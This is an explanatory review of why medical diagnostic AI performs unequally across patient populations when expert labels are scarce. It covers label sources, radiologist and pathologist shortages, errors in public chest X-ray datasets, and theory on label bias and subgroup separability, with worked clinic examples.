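# Unequal performance of medical AI across populations when expert labels are scarce: causes, bias analysis and clinical audit

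## Expert labels, diagnostic models and performance gaps

A diagnostic AI system is a computer program that uses a patient's medical data, such as a chest X-ray, a photograph of the retina or a scanned tissue slide, to estimate whether the patient has a particular disease. Developers build most of these systems by machine learning, which means they fit a statistical model to thousands of past cases with recorded diagnoses, rather than writing rules for recognising the disease.

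Diagnostic models often work better for some patients than for others. A performance gap is a difference between subgroups or sites in a stated measure, such as the share of ill patients the model detects. A subgroup is a set of patients who share an attribute, such as sex, skin tone or the type of scanner that took their images. A site is a hospital, clinic or screening programme with its own patients, equipment and staff. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) traces performance gaps to several causes, including a shortage of data from the worse-served group. A shortage of specialists deserves separate attention because developers need specialists' diagnoses both to train a model and to test whether it works.

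### From a case to a decision

A diagnostic model can be trained to detect a lung disease on chest X-rays. For each X-ray, or case, a qualified clinician provides an expert label, which is either a diagnosis ("disease present") or an outline of the diseased area. During training, a computer adjusts the model's parameters, often millions of them, until the model's outputs for the training cases are close to the labels. The model then returns a score for each new patient, usually a number between 0 and 1.

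To turn a model's score into a decision, somebody has to choose an operating threshold, the score above which the output counts as positive. The breast-screening product in *Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model* (2025), for instance, gives scores from 0 to 1 and has a threshold of 0.1. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that the threshold should be chosen on medical grounds, not to produce the best-looking statistics. Their example is a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A threshold of 10% means that surgeons accept up to nine needlessly extensive operations for each operation on a woman who does have cancer. Clinicians from different countries put the acceptable threshold anywhere between 5% (19 such operations per cancer)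 and 40% (three for every two cancers).

Developers fit the model to one set of labelled cases, tune it on a second, and test it on a third kept separate. They often choose the threshold on the tuning set, so errors in those labels can move the threshold even if the model is sound. The test set's labels serve as the reference standard, the best available statement of what each patient has. Hadjiiski, Cha and colleagues prefer this term to "ground truth" in *AAPM Task Group Report 273*, a set of recommendations from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, because hardly any medical test gives absolute truth.

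### Where labels come from

The cheapest labels come from the written reports that hospitals store with most images, which software can search for diagnoses. This used to require a specially trained language program for each project, but according to *The Evolution of Radiology Image Annotation* (2025), general-purpose large language models can now do it at scale with only suitable instructions. Radiologists write these reports for the treating doctor, and according to *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, they usually record what matters to the clinical question and leave out borderline findings. If a report doesn't mention a finding, the patient may not have it, or the radiologist may not have thought it worth reporting. *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels* (2026), which deals with knee MRI scans, therefore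 labels each finding as present, absent or not mentioned, whereas many datasets have only two categories. Hadjiiski and colleagues advise against using clinical reports as a reference standard. The requirements for training labels are lower, and *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers text-mined labels good enough to learn from, but argues that they limit how reliable a model can be when judged against a consensus of radiologists.

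A more expensive option is to have a clinician examine each image specifically to label it. This takes skilled time, and more of it when the task requires drawing outlines rather than answering yes or no. It avoids the problem of findings that the original report didn't mention, but another clinician might still label the same image differently.

Using a panel of expert readers reduces dependence on one person's judgement, but costs at least three times as much. How much it helps depends on why the readers disagree and how they resolve their disagreements. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) distinguish failures of detection (such as overlooking a thin fracture) from disagreements over where to draw the line (whether a heart is enlarged enough to count) and over classification (whether a shadow is infection or fluid).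 A majority vote handles overlooked fractures badly, because two readers who missed the fracture outvote the one who saw it. Counting a finding as present whenever any reader reports it solves that problem, but also accepts every over-cautious judgement. The most expensive option is adjudication, in which readers see one another's comments and try to reach agreement. Duggan and colleagues had readers do this anonymously online, in rounds, because a forceful colleague can sway the others in a meeting. With three readers and two rounds of discussion, a single X-ray can take nine readings.

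Biopsy and follow-up provide the most reliable labels for many diseases because they depend far less on how anyone read the original image. A pathologist examines tissue from the suspicious spot, or researchers wait, perhaps two years or longer, to see whether the disease appears. But pathologists disagree to some degree, as *Simplified Artificial Intelligence Terminology for Pathologists* acknowledges, and some patients move away or die of something else before follow-up ends. Doctors also order biopsies only when something already looks suspicious, a problem *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) calls label selection. Label selection does little harm beyond shrinking the sample if chance alone decides who gets a label. When the decision depends on the model's own output or a doctor's unrecorded hunch, results from labelled patients can be badly misleading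 about how the model performs on everyone else.

Because the kind of label affects the result, *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) recommends that studies report who produced the reference labels and what happened to the missing and disputed ones.

### Two clinics and one model

Suppose two clinics use the same model at the same threshold. Each sees 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease. The model flags 90 of the 100 patients with the disease at the first clinic and 70 at the second. It also wrongly flags 90 of the 900 healthy patients at each clinic.

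| | First clinic | Second clinic | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Ill patients flagged | 90 | 70 | 160 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 44% | 47% |

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the model flags. The underdiagnosis rate is the share of ill patients it misses, which is 10% in the first clinic and 30% in the second. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom the model does not flag. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who are ill. Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues (2026) note in *TRIAGE*, a review of how to evaluate diagnostic AI, that a missed case may delay treatment, while a false alarm can lead to anxiety, further tests and sometimes an invasive procedure.

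A developer who reports only the last column will state a sensitivity of 80%, which is true of neither clinic and doesn't show that the model misses three times as many ill patients in the second clinic as in the first. Overall accuracy shows even less of the gap, since the model is right about 900 patients in the first clinic (90%) and 880 in the second (88%). The clinics in this example are the same size, but pooled sensitivity is an average weighted by the number of ill patients from each site. If the second clinic supplied only one in twenty of them, the pooled figure would be 89% and would barely reflect the model's performance there.

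Two further measures describe the scores themselves. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It depends only on the ranking of the scores, so the choice of threshold doesn't affect it. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every score by 100 would leave AUROC unchanged, even though no patient would then reach a threshold of 10%. Two clinics can therefore have the same AUROC but very different sensitivities at the same threshold, for example if an older scanner lowers all the scores in one of them.

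Checking calibration would expose that shift. A model is well calibrated if, among patients with a score of 0.2, about 20 in 100 are ill. A rougher check compares the sum of the scores at a site with the number of ill patients. Pooling sites can hide errors from this check too. If the scores add up to 130 in the first clinic and 70 in the second, the total of 200 matches the number of ill patients, even though the model overstates the risk in one clinic and understates it in the other.

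### How a shortage of specialists does harm

The most familiar problem is that too few training labels come from the affected population. Clinicians who can label well are expensive and in demand everywhere, and where they are few, each hour of labelling takes time away from patient care. Standard training minimises the average error over all training cases, so a group that contributes 2% of the cases has roughly 2% of the weight in that average. This may not harm the model's performance on the group if the disease looks the same in everyone, but it does when the disease looks different in that group and the training data contain too few examples for the model to learn the difference.

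A population may also have plenty of labels, but of lower quality. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (Stanley, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this could happen. A less experienced radiologist may read all the images at a hospital that mainly serves one community. A poor scanner may make lesions harder to see. A program that extracts labels from reports may work poorly on reports in another language. Errors are called label noise when they affect all groups alike, and label bias when their frequency or direction differs between groups. Direction matters because a model can often still learn the right rule from enough cases when mistakes have no pattern, but if ill patients in one group are regularly labelled healthy, the model learns to make the same mistake.

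The third problem is the absence of local test labels, which can hide the other two. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging* describes places where general clinicians interpret the images, if anyone does. Such a clinic has no expert to identify the model's errors, so it has to rely on a performance figure measured elsewhere. Rana, Bhagat and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty*, use the term "health data poverty" for the wider condition and argue that institutions in low- and middle-income countries should build and control their own test datasets.

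Poor test labels can be more misleading than none. Suppose the second clinic does test the model, but the only reader is a general clinician who overlooks the same 30 faint cases that the model misses. Only 70 patients are then labeled ill, and the model finds all of them, so its measured sensitivity is 100%, higher than in the first clinic. The same happens if the clinic biopsies only the patients the model flags, because the 30 missed patients never receive a positive label.

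Remedies for one of these problems can leave the others unchanged or make them worse. A hospital that replaces scarce expert labels with text from hurried reports gets more labels, but they may be more biased. Newer training methods learn much of what they need from unlabelled images, which eases the shortage of training labels, but *Rethinking AI in Medical Imaging* (2026) cautions that these methods still need careful validation. Validation requires people who can tell whether the patient was ill.

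### What a gap does and does not prove

Some gaps come from the patients' circumstances and would remain even with the best possible model. Petersen and colleagues give the example of breast tissue, which partly covers the lungs on a frontal chest X-ray and can make some diseases harder to see in women. Ultrasound images of obese patients tend to be less clear. Images can also be equally good across groups but lack information that matters more in one group, such as hormone levels. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, point out that even an ideal predictor will usually score differently in groups whose health differs; the causal account of gaps explains when to expect this. In the two-clinic example, the second clinic may see patients earlier, when the disease has barely begun to show.

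None of this helps the 30 patients whom the model misses, but it does affect which remedies might work. More training labels will not make up for a blurred image, whereas a better scanner or an additional test might. Making the model worse in the first clinic would also close the gap, but this "levelling down", as critics call it, would benefit nobody in either clinic.

Labelling errors can also create an apparent gap. Suppose a reader in the first clinic mislabels 50 healthy patients as ill, at random. The model flags one healthy patient in ten, so it flags about five of these 50. It now appears to have found 95 of 150 ill patients, a sensitivity of 63%. The model seems to perform worse in this clinic than in the other, when it actually performs better here and its output has not changed. When a clinic has few ill patients, chance can also produce a gap this large.

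Equal sensitivity and specificity are just as hard to interpret. Suppose the model reaches 90% on both measures in both clinics, but only 20 of the second clinic's 1,000 patients are ill. In that clinic, the model flags 18 ill patients and 98 healthy ones. A flagged patient has a 50% chance of being ill in the first clinic and a 16% chance in the second, where most follow-up tests would be done on healthy patients. Raising the threshold in the second clinic would improve that percentage, but the model would tend to miss more ill patients. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, note that many definitions of fairness are mathematically incompatible for reasons of this kind, so the choice between them has to depend on what the clinic uses the model for.

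Pfohl and colleagues stress that fairness is a property of the effects of using a model in a particular place, not of the model itself. Equal sensitivity will not give patients at two clinics equal care if those flagged at one see a specialist within a week, while those flagged at the other wait six months or cannot afford the journey.

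## Surveys of where specialists and labelled data are, and how reliable the labels are

Surveys can show where specialists and labelled cases are missing, and experts can re-read old images to find how often the labels are wrong. Neither kind of study shows whether patients are harmed. To learn that, researchers must run a model on patients and establish what disease they had, which is hardest where there are the fewest specialists.

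### Specialists per million people

Many global figures for radiologists come from one database, the *Medical imAGIng and Nuclear mEdicine global resources database (IMAGINE)*, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compiles from official statistics, professional societies and individual experts. The *Lancet Oncology Commission on Medical Imaging and Nuclear Medicine* (Hricak, Abdel-Wahab and colleagues, 2021) used it to compare countries by income group.

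| Radiologists per million people | Lowest country | Median country | Highest country | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-income countries | 13.9 | 93.1 | 194 | 97.9 |
| Upper-middle-income countries | 1.5 | 30.6 | 118 | 66.8 |
| Lower-middle-income countries | 0.4 | 6.9 | 68.4 | 22.3 |
| Low-income countries | 0.1 | 1.1 | 3.9 | 1.9 |

The best-staffed low-income country has fewer radiologists per person than the worst-staffed high-income country. The medians describe a typical country better than the means do. Given the published quartiles, the simple average for the upper-middle-income group can be at most about 56, so the mean of 66.8 must come from another calculation, probably one that gives populous countries more weight.

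Newer publications often repeat old numbers. *Closing the Cancer Imaging Gap with Pragmatic Innovation* (2025) gives the rounded 2021 medians of 93 radiologists per million people in high-income countries and one per million in low-income countries. *How Many Radiologists Are There in the World?*, a page from the imaging software company Collective Minds, cites IAEA data for December 2022. It gives a world total of 345,475 radiologists, with 794 in low-income countries that had a combined population of 697 million.

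These counts are rough. The IAEA warns that contributors supply the data voluntarily and that its accuracy depends on them. *Current status of radiologist staffing, education and training* reports that European Union member states have between 51 and 270 radiologists per million people, with an average of 127. Hricak and colleagues list 194 as the highest figure for any country, so the two surveys must differ in their dates or in whom they count as a radiologist. Counts in rich countries can also be wrong. The College of American Pathologists (CAP) reports that by 2020 a standard count of US pathologists was 39% too low. Errors of this size are still small compared with a ratio of more than 80 to 1.

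Biopsy labels depend on pathologists, who are scarcer still. *Constant demand patchy supply*, in The Pathologist, reports that Andrey Bychkov counted about 108,000 of them in 162 countries and territories between 2019 and 2022, an average of 14 per million people. The country figures in The Pathologist's *Worldwide pathologist data* include 77 per million in Australia, 48 in Canada, 16 in Brazil, 8 in China and 1 in Bangladesh. Burundi had two pathologists in total. *Development of an online teaching platform*, a paper on training pathologists in sub-Saharan Africa, gives an average of one per million people for Africa, compared with one per 15,000 to 20,000 (50 to 67 per million) in the US and UK.

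Cardiologists, who label heart tracings and ultrasound images, are similarly scarce. *Evaluating the digital health technology landscape in sub-Saharan Africa* (Segun-Omosehin, Omiye and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that Nigeria has one cardiologist for every 475,000 people. Up to 18% of countries in sub-Saharan Africa had no registered cardiologist in 2020.

National averages also don't show how access to specialists varies within a country. Brazil has about 109 radiologists per million people, more than the typical high-income country, but *Radiology in Brazil and the global resolution on strengthening medical imaging* reports 132 per million in the southeast and fewer than 50 in the north. In Botswana, *An audit of licenced radiological equipment and personnel in Botswana* found 15 radiologists, of whom ten worked in private practice and four in the public sector. A dataset from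 a private hospital in such a country would count as local data, though most of the country's patients might never go there.

Wealthy health systems are short of radiologists by their own standards. The Royal College of Radiologists' *2025 clinical radiology workforce census report* puts the UK's shortfall of consultants at 32%. Demand for complex imaging there grew by 9% in a year, while the workforce grew by 4.3%. According to Radiology Business' *‘Cancer crisis’*, a commission convened by *The Lancet Oncology* projects a global shortage of about 725,000 radiologists by 2050, mostly in Asia (389,000) and Africa (275,000), compared with 2,000 in North America. The projected shortage is more than twice the number of radiologists in the world in 2022.

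Labelling a test set of 1,000 X-rays can take up to 9,000 readings if three radiologists each read every X-ray once and then again in two rounds of discussion. At an assumed one minute per reading, that is 150 hours, or nearly four full-time weeks for one person. A large US hospital could spread this over many staff, but in Botswana's public sector it would equal most of a month's work for one of the four radiologists.

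Small hospitals also find it harder to fund a local test set. Idoko, Paudel and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, modelled the costs and savings of adding AI to CT scans for stroke, and estimated that a hospital would need about 3,992 patients a year to break even. Labelling a local test set costs roughly the same whether the hospital sees 500 such patients a year or 5,000.

### Where the datasets come from

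Labelled data are concentrated in a few countries. Celi, Cellini and colleagues (2022), in *Sources of bias in artificial intelligence that perpetuate healthcare disparities*, began with 30,576 papers from 2019 in PubMed, an index of medical research. They trained a language model to pick out original studies that applied AI to clinical questions, which left 7,314. They then checked by hand where the data came from in two random samples of 300 papers each. Of these 600 papers, 505 named a country. The data came from the US in 206 papers, China in 69, the UK in 34 and Germany in 29. Five papers used data from India and two used data from Africa, one from Zambia and one from South Africa.

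The US share is less certain than the pooled 41% suggests, because it was 49% in one sample and 33% in the other. A difference that large would very rarely arise by chance if both samples came from the same pool and the reviewers tagged them in the same way. The tally also lists four datasets as North Korean, but some or all of them may be South Korean. Neither problem affects the finding that African data were almost absent.

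Celi and colleagues counted papers, so a public dataset would count once for each paper that used it. This is a fair measure of influence but a poor guide to how many patients' records exist in each country. Hospitals in Lagos or Dhaka may hold large archives that nobody has labelled or released.

Much of the research on AI for chest X-rays depends on data from a few hospitals. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* describes four public collections, which together contain about 874,000 images, as the backbone of most recent studies. MIMIC-CXR (377,110 images) comes from one hospital in Boston, CheXpert (224,316) from Stanford in California, ChestX-ray14 (112,120) from a government research hospital in Maryland, and PadChest (160,868) from a hospital in Spain. More than four-fifths of the images are therefore American. The patients are also unusual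 for their own countries: MIMIC-CXR over-represents intensive-care patients, and ChestX-ray14 has no children.

Few of these images have labels from experts who looked at them. Collections labelled entirely this way, like the Japanese JSRT dataset, often contain fewer than 1,000 images. They may be large enough to test a model for a common disease but are usually too small to train one.

*Between the hype and harm* (Tapera and Mgutshini, 2026) reviewed the literature on AI and health equity in sub-Saharan Africa and found 23 relevant sources. Many of them warn that models built on foreign data may misdiagnose African patients. This is plausible, but not every foreign model will necessarily fail there, and the warning rests largely on argument in this literature, where only four of the 23 sources were empirical studies.

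Medical AI has also shown a benefit in a randomised trial in Nigeria, which Segun-Omosehin and colleagues describe in a review. The trial tested screening for peripartum cardiomyopathy, a weakness of the heart muscle that develops around childbirth. Screening with AI-equipped heart monitors, including a digital stethoscope, found twice as many cases as usual obstetric care. A model can be useful where cardiologists are scarce, even if it misses more cases there than it would elsewhere. The same review lists several Kenyan companies that offer AI health services but finds no published validation studies of their products in Kenya or any other African country, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether patients benefit.

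### What experts found when they re-read public datasets

Many of the labels in the two largest collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, are wrong, and software seems to have introduced most of the errors. The labels come from the CheXpert labeller, a program that applies fixed rules to the text of radiology reports to detect 14 findings. For their 2025 study of public chest X-ray datasets, Rafferty and Rajan asked two board-certified radiologists to check 120 images from each collection, 20 for each of six labels. The radiologists recorded whether they agreed with each label and, if not, what they would put instead. The table gives the number of images, out of 20, on which each radiologist agreed with the label.

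| Label in the dataset | MIMIC-CXR, first reader | MIMIC-CXR, second reader | CheXpert, first reader | CheXpert, second reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | 17 | 16 | 17 | 15 |
| Enlarged heart | 16 | 19 | 10 | 13 |
| Fluid around the lung | 11 | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Pneumonia | 9 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Collapsed lung | 6 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Lung cancer | 3 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

In all, the first radiologist disagreed with the MIMIC-CXR label on 58 of the 120 images and the second on 49. For CheXpert, the paper reports 61 and 60 disagreements, although its figures for the six labels imply 62 for the first radiologist.

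To find the source of the errors, Rafferty and Rajan checked the original report for every image where at least one radiologist had disagreed with the label. The report matched the radiologists' alternative in 61 of 71 cases (86%) in MIMIC-CXR and 64 of 70 (91%) in CheXpert. The hospital's radiologist had usually read the X-ray much as the new experts did, and the program had then misread the report. One report ends with "no focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", but the program labelled the X-ray as pneumonia, so a model that correctly found no pneumonia would be scored as wrong.

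Extraction errors are easier to fix than radiologists' errors because the correct finding is already in the report. Better software can recover it, and newer language models handle negation far better than fixed rules do. If the radiologist missed the disease, no program can find it in the report.

Some of the published totals for MIMIC-CXR can't be right. The paper divides the 71 disputed cases into 61 in which the report matched the experts, 8 in which it matched the dataset and 5 in which it matched neither, but these add up to 74. It also gives 24 as the number of images on which only one of the two radiologists disagreed with the label, but that number has to be odd if they disagreed with it 58 and 49 times. These errors hardly affect the main finding, since 61 out of 74 would still be 82%.

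More importantly, the overall error rate may not hold for the full datasets, because Rafferty and Rajan took equal numbers of images for each label. This gave rare and difficult findings far more weight than they have in the full datasets. In the larger set of MIMIC-CXR images they prepared for other experiments, 45% had the label "no finding", on which agreement was high. Weighting the six labels by their frequency in that set would raise agreement from 52–59% to around 70%. The same adjustment for CheXpert gives about 56%, which is still poor.

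The figures for lung cancer may also understate how reliable the labels are. In the versions the study used, neither dataset has a "lung cancer" label. Rafferty and Rajan gave that name to the label "lung lesion" on the advice of a consultant radiologist, but a lesion need not be cancer. Without these 20 images, agreement on the other 100 would be 59% and 65% for the two readers of MIMIC-CXR and 52% for both readers of CheXpert, so the renaming explains only a small part of the disagreement.

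The experts also disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images in each dataset. In most of these cases, one accepted the label while the other saw nothing wrong or couldn't make out the disease. Rafferty and Rajan attribute this to image quality and the difficulty of seeing subtle disease on a frontal X-ray. More readings of the same kind may not settle which expert is right, but a CT scan or later follow-up might.

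### How label errors come to differ between populations

Errors in a Boston dataset matter most for unequal performance if they are more common in some patient groups than in others. Rafferty and Rajan break agreement down by finding, not by patient group, so their results can't show whether this is the case. Researchers could measure it directly by having the same experts re-read images from two populations, without knowing which population each image came from, and checking those readings against biopsies or follow-up in both. Surveys of hospitals provide weaker evidence because they record conditions that make errors more likely but don't count the errors.

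The experience of the person reading the scan is one such condition. *Neurosurgical management of paediatric central nervous system tumours* surveyed hospitals in many countries that treat children with brain tumours. Every hospital had a radiologist, but only 8 of 15 hospitals in countries with low human development had a neuroradiologist, who specialises in the brain and spine, compared with 88 of 100 elsewhere. In the other seven, general radiologists or other doctors presumably read the scans. They probably make more mistakes on rare tumours, though the survey didn't test this. They might call too many scans abnormal out of caution, or overlook a type of tumour they have never seen.

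*Radiologist workforce challenges and the burden of image interpretation in Ghana* cites research from South Africa, where a report on an X-ray can take up to ten days and most X-rays never get one. A developer who builds a dataset from reports can use only the minority of X-rays that have them. If radiologists prioritize the sickest patients, the dataset will contain too much severe disease and too few of the mild or early cases that are hardest to detect.

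Where reports exist, their language affects how well software can read them. The PadChest team couldn't rely on a program written for English, so they trained a neural network on Spanish reports and had people check 27% of the reports by hand. When Rafferty and Rajan matched PadChest's labels to those of the American datasets, they had to leave out some Spanish terms, such as *opacidad* (opacity), because they were too broad to match a single finding. A patient whose radiologist used that word could have the same disease as a patient in Boston but a different label, or none. The error rates for MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert don't apply to PadChest, because the two radiologists didn't check any of its images.

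Poor equipment can make even an expert's labels less accurate. Hricak and colleagues report one CT scanner for every 25,000 people in high-income countries and one for every 1.7 million in low-income countries, where power cuts are common and it may take months to get a technician to repair a broken machine. *Closing the Cancer Imaging Gap with Pragmatic Innovation* reports that disadvantaged patients are also more likely to have lower-quality images. Poor images probably lead to more missed disease than false positives, because a blurred X-ray is more likely to hide a small tumour than to create the appearance of one. This would produce label bias, with a larger share of ill patients labelled healthy in disadvantaged populations.

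The scanners that can resolve doubtful diagnoses are scarcest where such diagnoses are most common. *Global disparities in access to diagnostics and therapies* reports 27.10 MRI scanners per million people in high-income countries and 0.18 in low-income ones. For PET-CT scanners, which show how far a cancer has spread, the figures are 3.43 and 0.01. Doctors in low-income countries often have to judge the stage of a lung cancer from an X-ray, so the stages recorded in datasets from those countries will be less accurate even if the doctors are equally skilled.

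*Challenges in the diagnosis and management of IBD* explains that doctors in sub-Saharan Africa can't diagnose inflammatory bowel disease until a pathologist has examined the tissue and ruled out infection. The region has about one pathologist per million people, so many patients may never get this examination. Some will keep a mistaken diagnosis of infection in their records, and a model trained on those records would learn to repeat it.

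Follow-up can replace biopsy only if patients come back. In the survey of children's brain tumours, the median hospital in high-income countries reported still following up 100% of its patients one year after treatment, compared with 90% in upper-middle-income countries and 67.5% in lower-middle-income countries.

Selective confirmation, in which only some people with a disease get a definite diagnosis, may be the largest source of bias. The Lancet Oncology commission on the cancer workforce estimates that one in three cancers worldwide, and more than 60% in parts of Africa, are undiagnosed, according to The Star's *Expert in Australia warns of a global cancer workforce shortfall by 2050* (2026). Patients who never reached a hospital are missing from datasets, but those who had a scan and no biopsy may be included with the label "no cancer", which is worse because a model learns from the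 wrong label. The commission's estimate covers both groups and doesn't give the size of each.

Suppose 1,000 people at one hospital have a scan, and 100 of them have cancer. A model flags 80 of these 100 and also 90 of the 900 healthy people, so its true sensitivity is 80% and 47% of the people it flags have cancer. The hospital can confirm only 40 of the cancers, mostly advanced ones that are easy to see, and its records list the other 60 patients as healthy. The model flags 38 of the confirmed 40, which gives a measured sensitivity of 95%. It also flags 42 of the 60 unconfirmed patients, but all 42 count as false alarms, so the measured share of flagged people who have cancer falls to 22%. The records therefore make the model appear to miss almost nobody and raise far too many false alarms. If a manager responded by raising the operating threshold, the model would stop flagging some of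 the 42 patients whose cancer only it had found.

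## Why theory expects gaps when labels are scarce or biased

A shortage of labels from one patient group doesn't always make a model worse for that group. The effect depends largely on how much the link between image and disease differs between groups.

### When a few labels are enough

Petersen and colleagues divide a model's expected squared error in a group into three parts:

expected error = (systematic error)² + variance + irreducible error

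The systematic error is the distance between the best possible prediction and the model's average prediction over many training sets researchers might have drawn. Variance measures how much the prediction changes from one training set to the next. The irreducible error remains even for the best possible predictor, because an image often leaves some doubt about whether the patient is ill. More training cases from a group can reduce the systematic error and the variance, but not the irreducible error.

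Labels from the majority may be enough if the disease looks the same in everyone. If it looks different, a simple model that can apply only one rule will learn one that suits the majority, whose cases dominate the average training error. A flexible model can learn a separate rule for the minority, but only from few cases, so its variance is high. Petersen and colleagues discuss a 2020 chest X-ray study by Larrazabal and colleagues, whose models were probably flexible enough to suit both sexes. These models still performed worse on whichever sex was in the minority than models trained on that sex alone.

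In the same study, even models trained only on women detected some conditions, such as a collapsed lung, less well in women than in men. More labels from women would probably not have closed that gap. Petersen and colleagues, who trained models to diagnose Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, found that replacing some of the men in the training set with women slightly improved performance in both sexes. This can happen when the link between image and disease is the same in both groups but one group's data are noisier, so the model learns more from each case in the other group.

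Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, looked for a way to tell in advance which groups need labels of their own. They start from a network's representation, the list of numbers it computes from an image just before its final decision. Among patients with the same diagnosis, they compare the distribution of these numbers in two groups, using a distance that runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). They then consider training the final decision step twice, on datasets that differ only in their mix of the two groups. If the distance is at most ε, their theorem limits how much the mix can matter:

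change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

The final step uses only the representation. If ill patients in both groups have similar representations, and healthy patients in both groups do too, a rule that works for one group will work for the other.

The theorem holds only if the disease is equally common in both groups or the measure of accuracy gives ill and healthy patients equal weight, as it does in the paper's experiments. The theorem's statement omits this condition. Suppose the representation carries no information about the patient, and 90% of one group and 10% of an equally large second group are ill. The distance is then 0. A model trained only on the first group will classify everyone as ill, and a model trained only on the second will classify everyone as healthy. Each model is correct for half of all patients, but in the first group the first model is 90%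 accurate and the second is 10% accurate.

The guarantee is also loose. In a test with handwritten digits in two colours, the distance between the colours was about 0.085, which would allow a group's accuracy to change by 17 percentage points, but accuracy hardly changed. The evidence that the method is useful in practice therefore comes from experiments, in which groups with a larger distance were consistently more sensitive to the mix.

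A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not its final round of training included any. A skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its training data included none from that source. Neither a group's rarity in the original training data nor poor initial performance on that group predicted whether it would benefit from more labels. When Alloula and colleagues adapted two large radiology models, balancing the data by X-ray view or procedure raised average subgroup accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect.

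This suggests that a hospital with little time for labelling should prioritize images from unfamiliar equipment. But the experiments divided a fixed number of labels between groups and assumed those labels were correct. The chest X-ray task was to detect fluid around the lung in MIMIC-CXR, where many labels are wrong.

### Three sources of bias in a dataset

Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases for Fair and Robust Image Analysis*, distinguish a patient's true condition from the label in the dataset, and image features caused by the disease from those that reveal the patient's group. They call a dataset unbiased if the group features do not help predict the label once the disease features are known. Three mechanisms can violate this condition. For each, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, give one medical example in which the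 difference is an artefact of how health care works and one in which it is medically real.

| Mechanism | What differs between groups | Artefact of health care | Real difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation disparity | How the same disease looks | Regions refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of disease | Breast density makes breast cancer look different in men and women |
| Prevalence disparity | How common the disease is | Unequal access to skin clinics distorts how common a disease appears in each racial group | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people |
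| Annotation disparity | How the same disease is labelled | Software labels reports less accurately in some languages | Doctors consider age when they distinguish osteoporosis from similar diseases |

A shortage of specialists can contribute to all three, through late referrals, patients who never reach a clinic and labels from less qualified readers.

The mechanisms call for different remedies. If unequal access has distorted prevalence, developers can restore the right proportions by giving some cases more weight, provided the dataset contains enough kinds of patients. Reweighting won't correct for late referral, because the images of early disease are missing. *No Fair Lunch* expresses doubt that any general method can fix an unfair presentation disparity without better data. For annotation disparities, it suggests relabelling the cases under one consistent policy.

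Real differences need no correction, and a model that ignored them would be less accurate. To decide whether a difference is real, Jones and colleagues suggest imagining an unbiased setting in which the model might be used and asking whether the difference would still exist there. Alzheimer's disease would still be more common in older people, but the language of a report would not affect who was ill.

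### Subgroup separability

Whether biased labels harm one group or everyone depends on subgroup separability, which is how well a model can tell a patient's group from the image alone. Jones and Glocker start from a basic law of probability:

p(y|x) = Σ p(y|x,a) p(a|x)

Here x is the image, y the label and a the group, and the sum runs over all groups. The left side is the probability of a label given the image, which the model is trained to estimate. It is an average of the probabilities within each group, weighted by the probability that the patient belongs to that group given the image.

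Suppose a certain shadow on an X-ray always means disease. Clinicians in a city label every patient with this shadow as ill, but those in a rural district label only 40% of such patients that way. A model learns these rates perfectly and flags patients who score above 0.5. If the X-ray reveals where the patient comes from, the model gives city patients with the shadow a score of 1 and rural patients with it a score of 0.4. It therefore misses every rural patient with the shadow, although the rural clinicians found 40% of them.

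If the X-ray contains no information about where the patient comes from, everyone with the shadow gets the same score. When 20% of these patients are rural, the score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88. The model flags them all, and the labelling errors do no harm at this threshold. When 90% are rural, the score is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46, and the model misses everyone with the shadow in both places, so a comparison of the two groups would find no gap.

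Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, derive these two extremes for underdiagnosis in one group. Real datasets lie between them. To measure separability, the researchers trained classifiers to predict the patient's group. The AUROC ranged from 0.642 for sex in photographs of the retina to 0.986 for sex in chest X-rays. In skin images it was 0.723 for sex and 0.891 for skin type, and in chest X-rays it was above 0.9 for every attribute they tested, including race. The lowest figure comes from the smallest dataset, and a classifier trained on more retinal images might do better. These figures are therefore closer to a lower limit on how well group can be predicted from an image than to a fixed property of the image.

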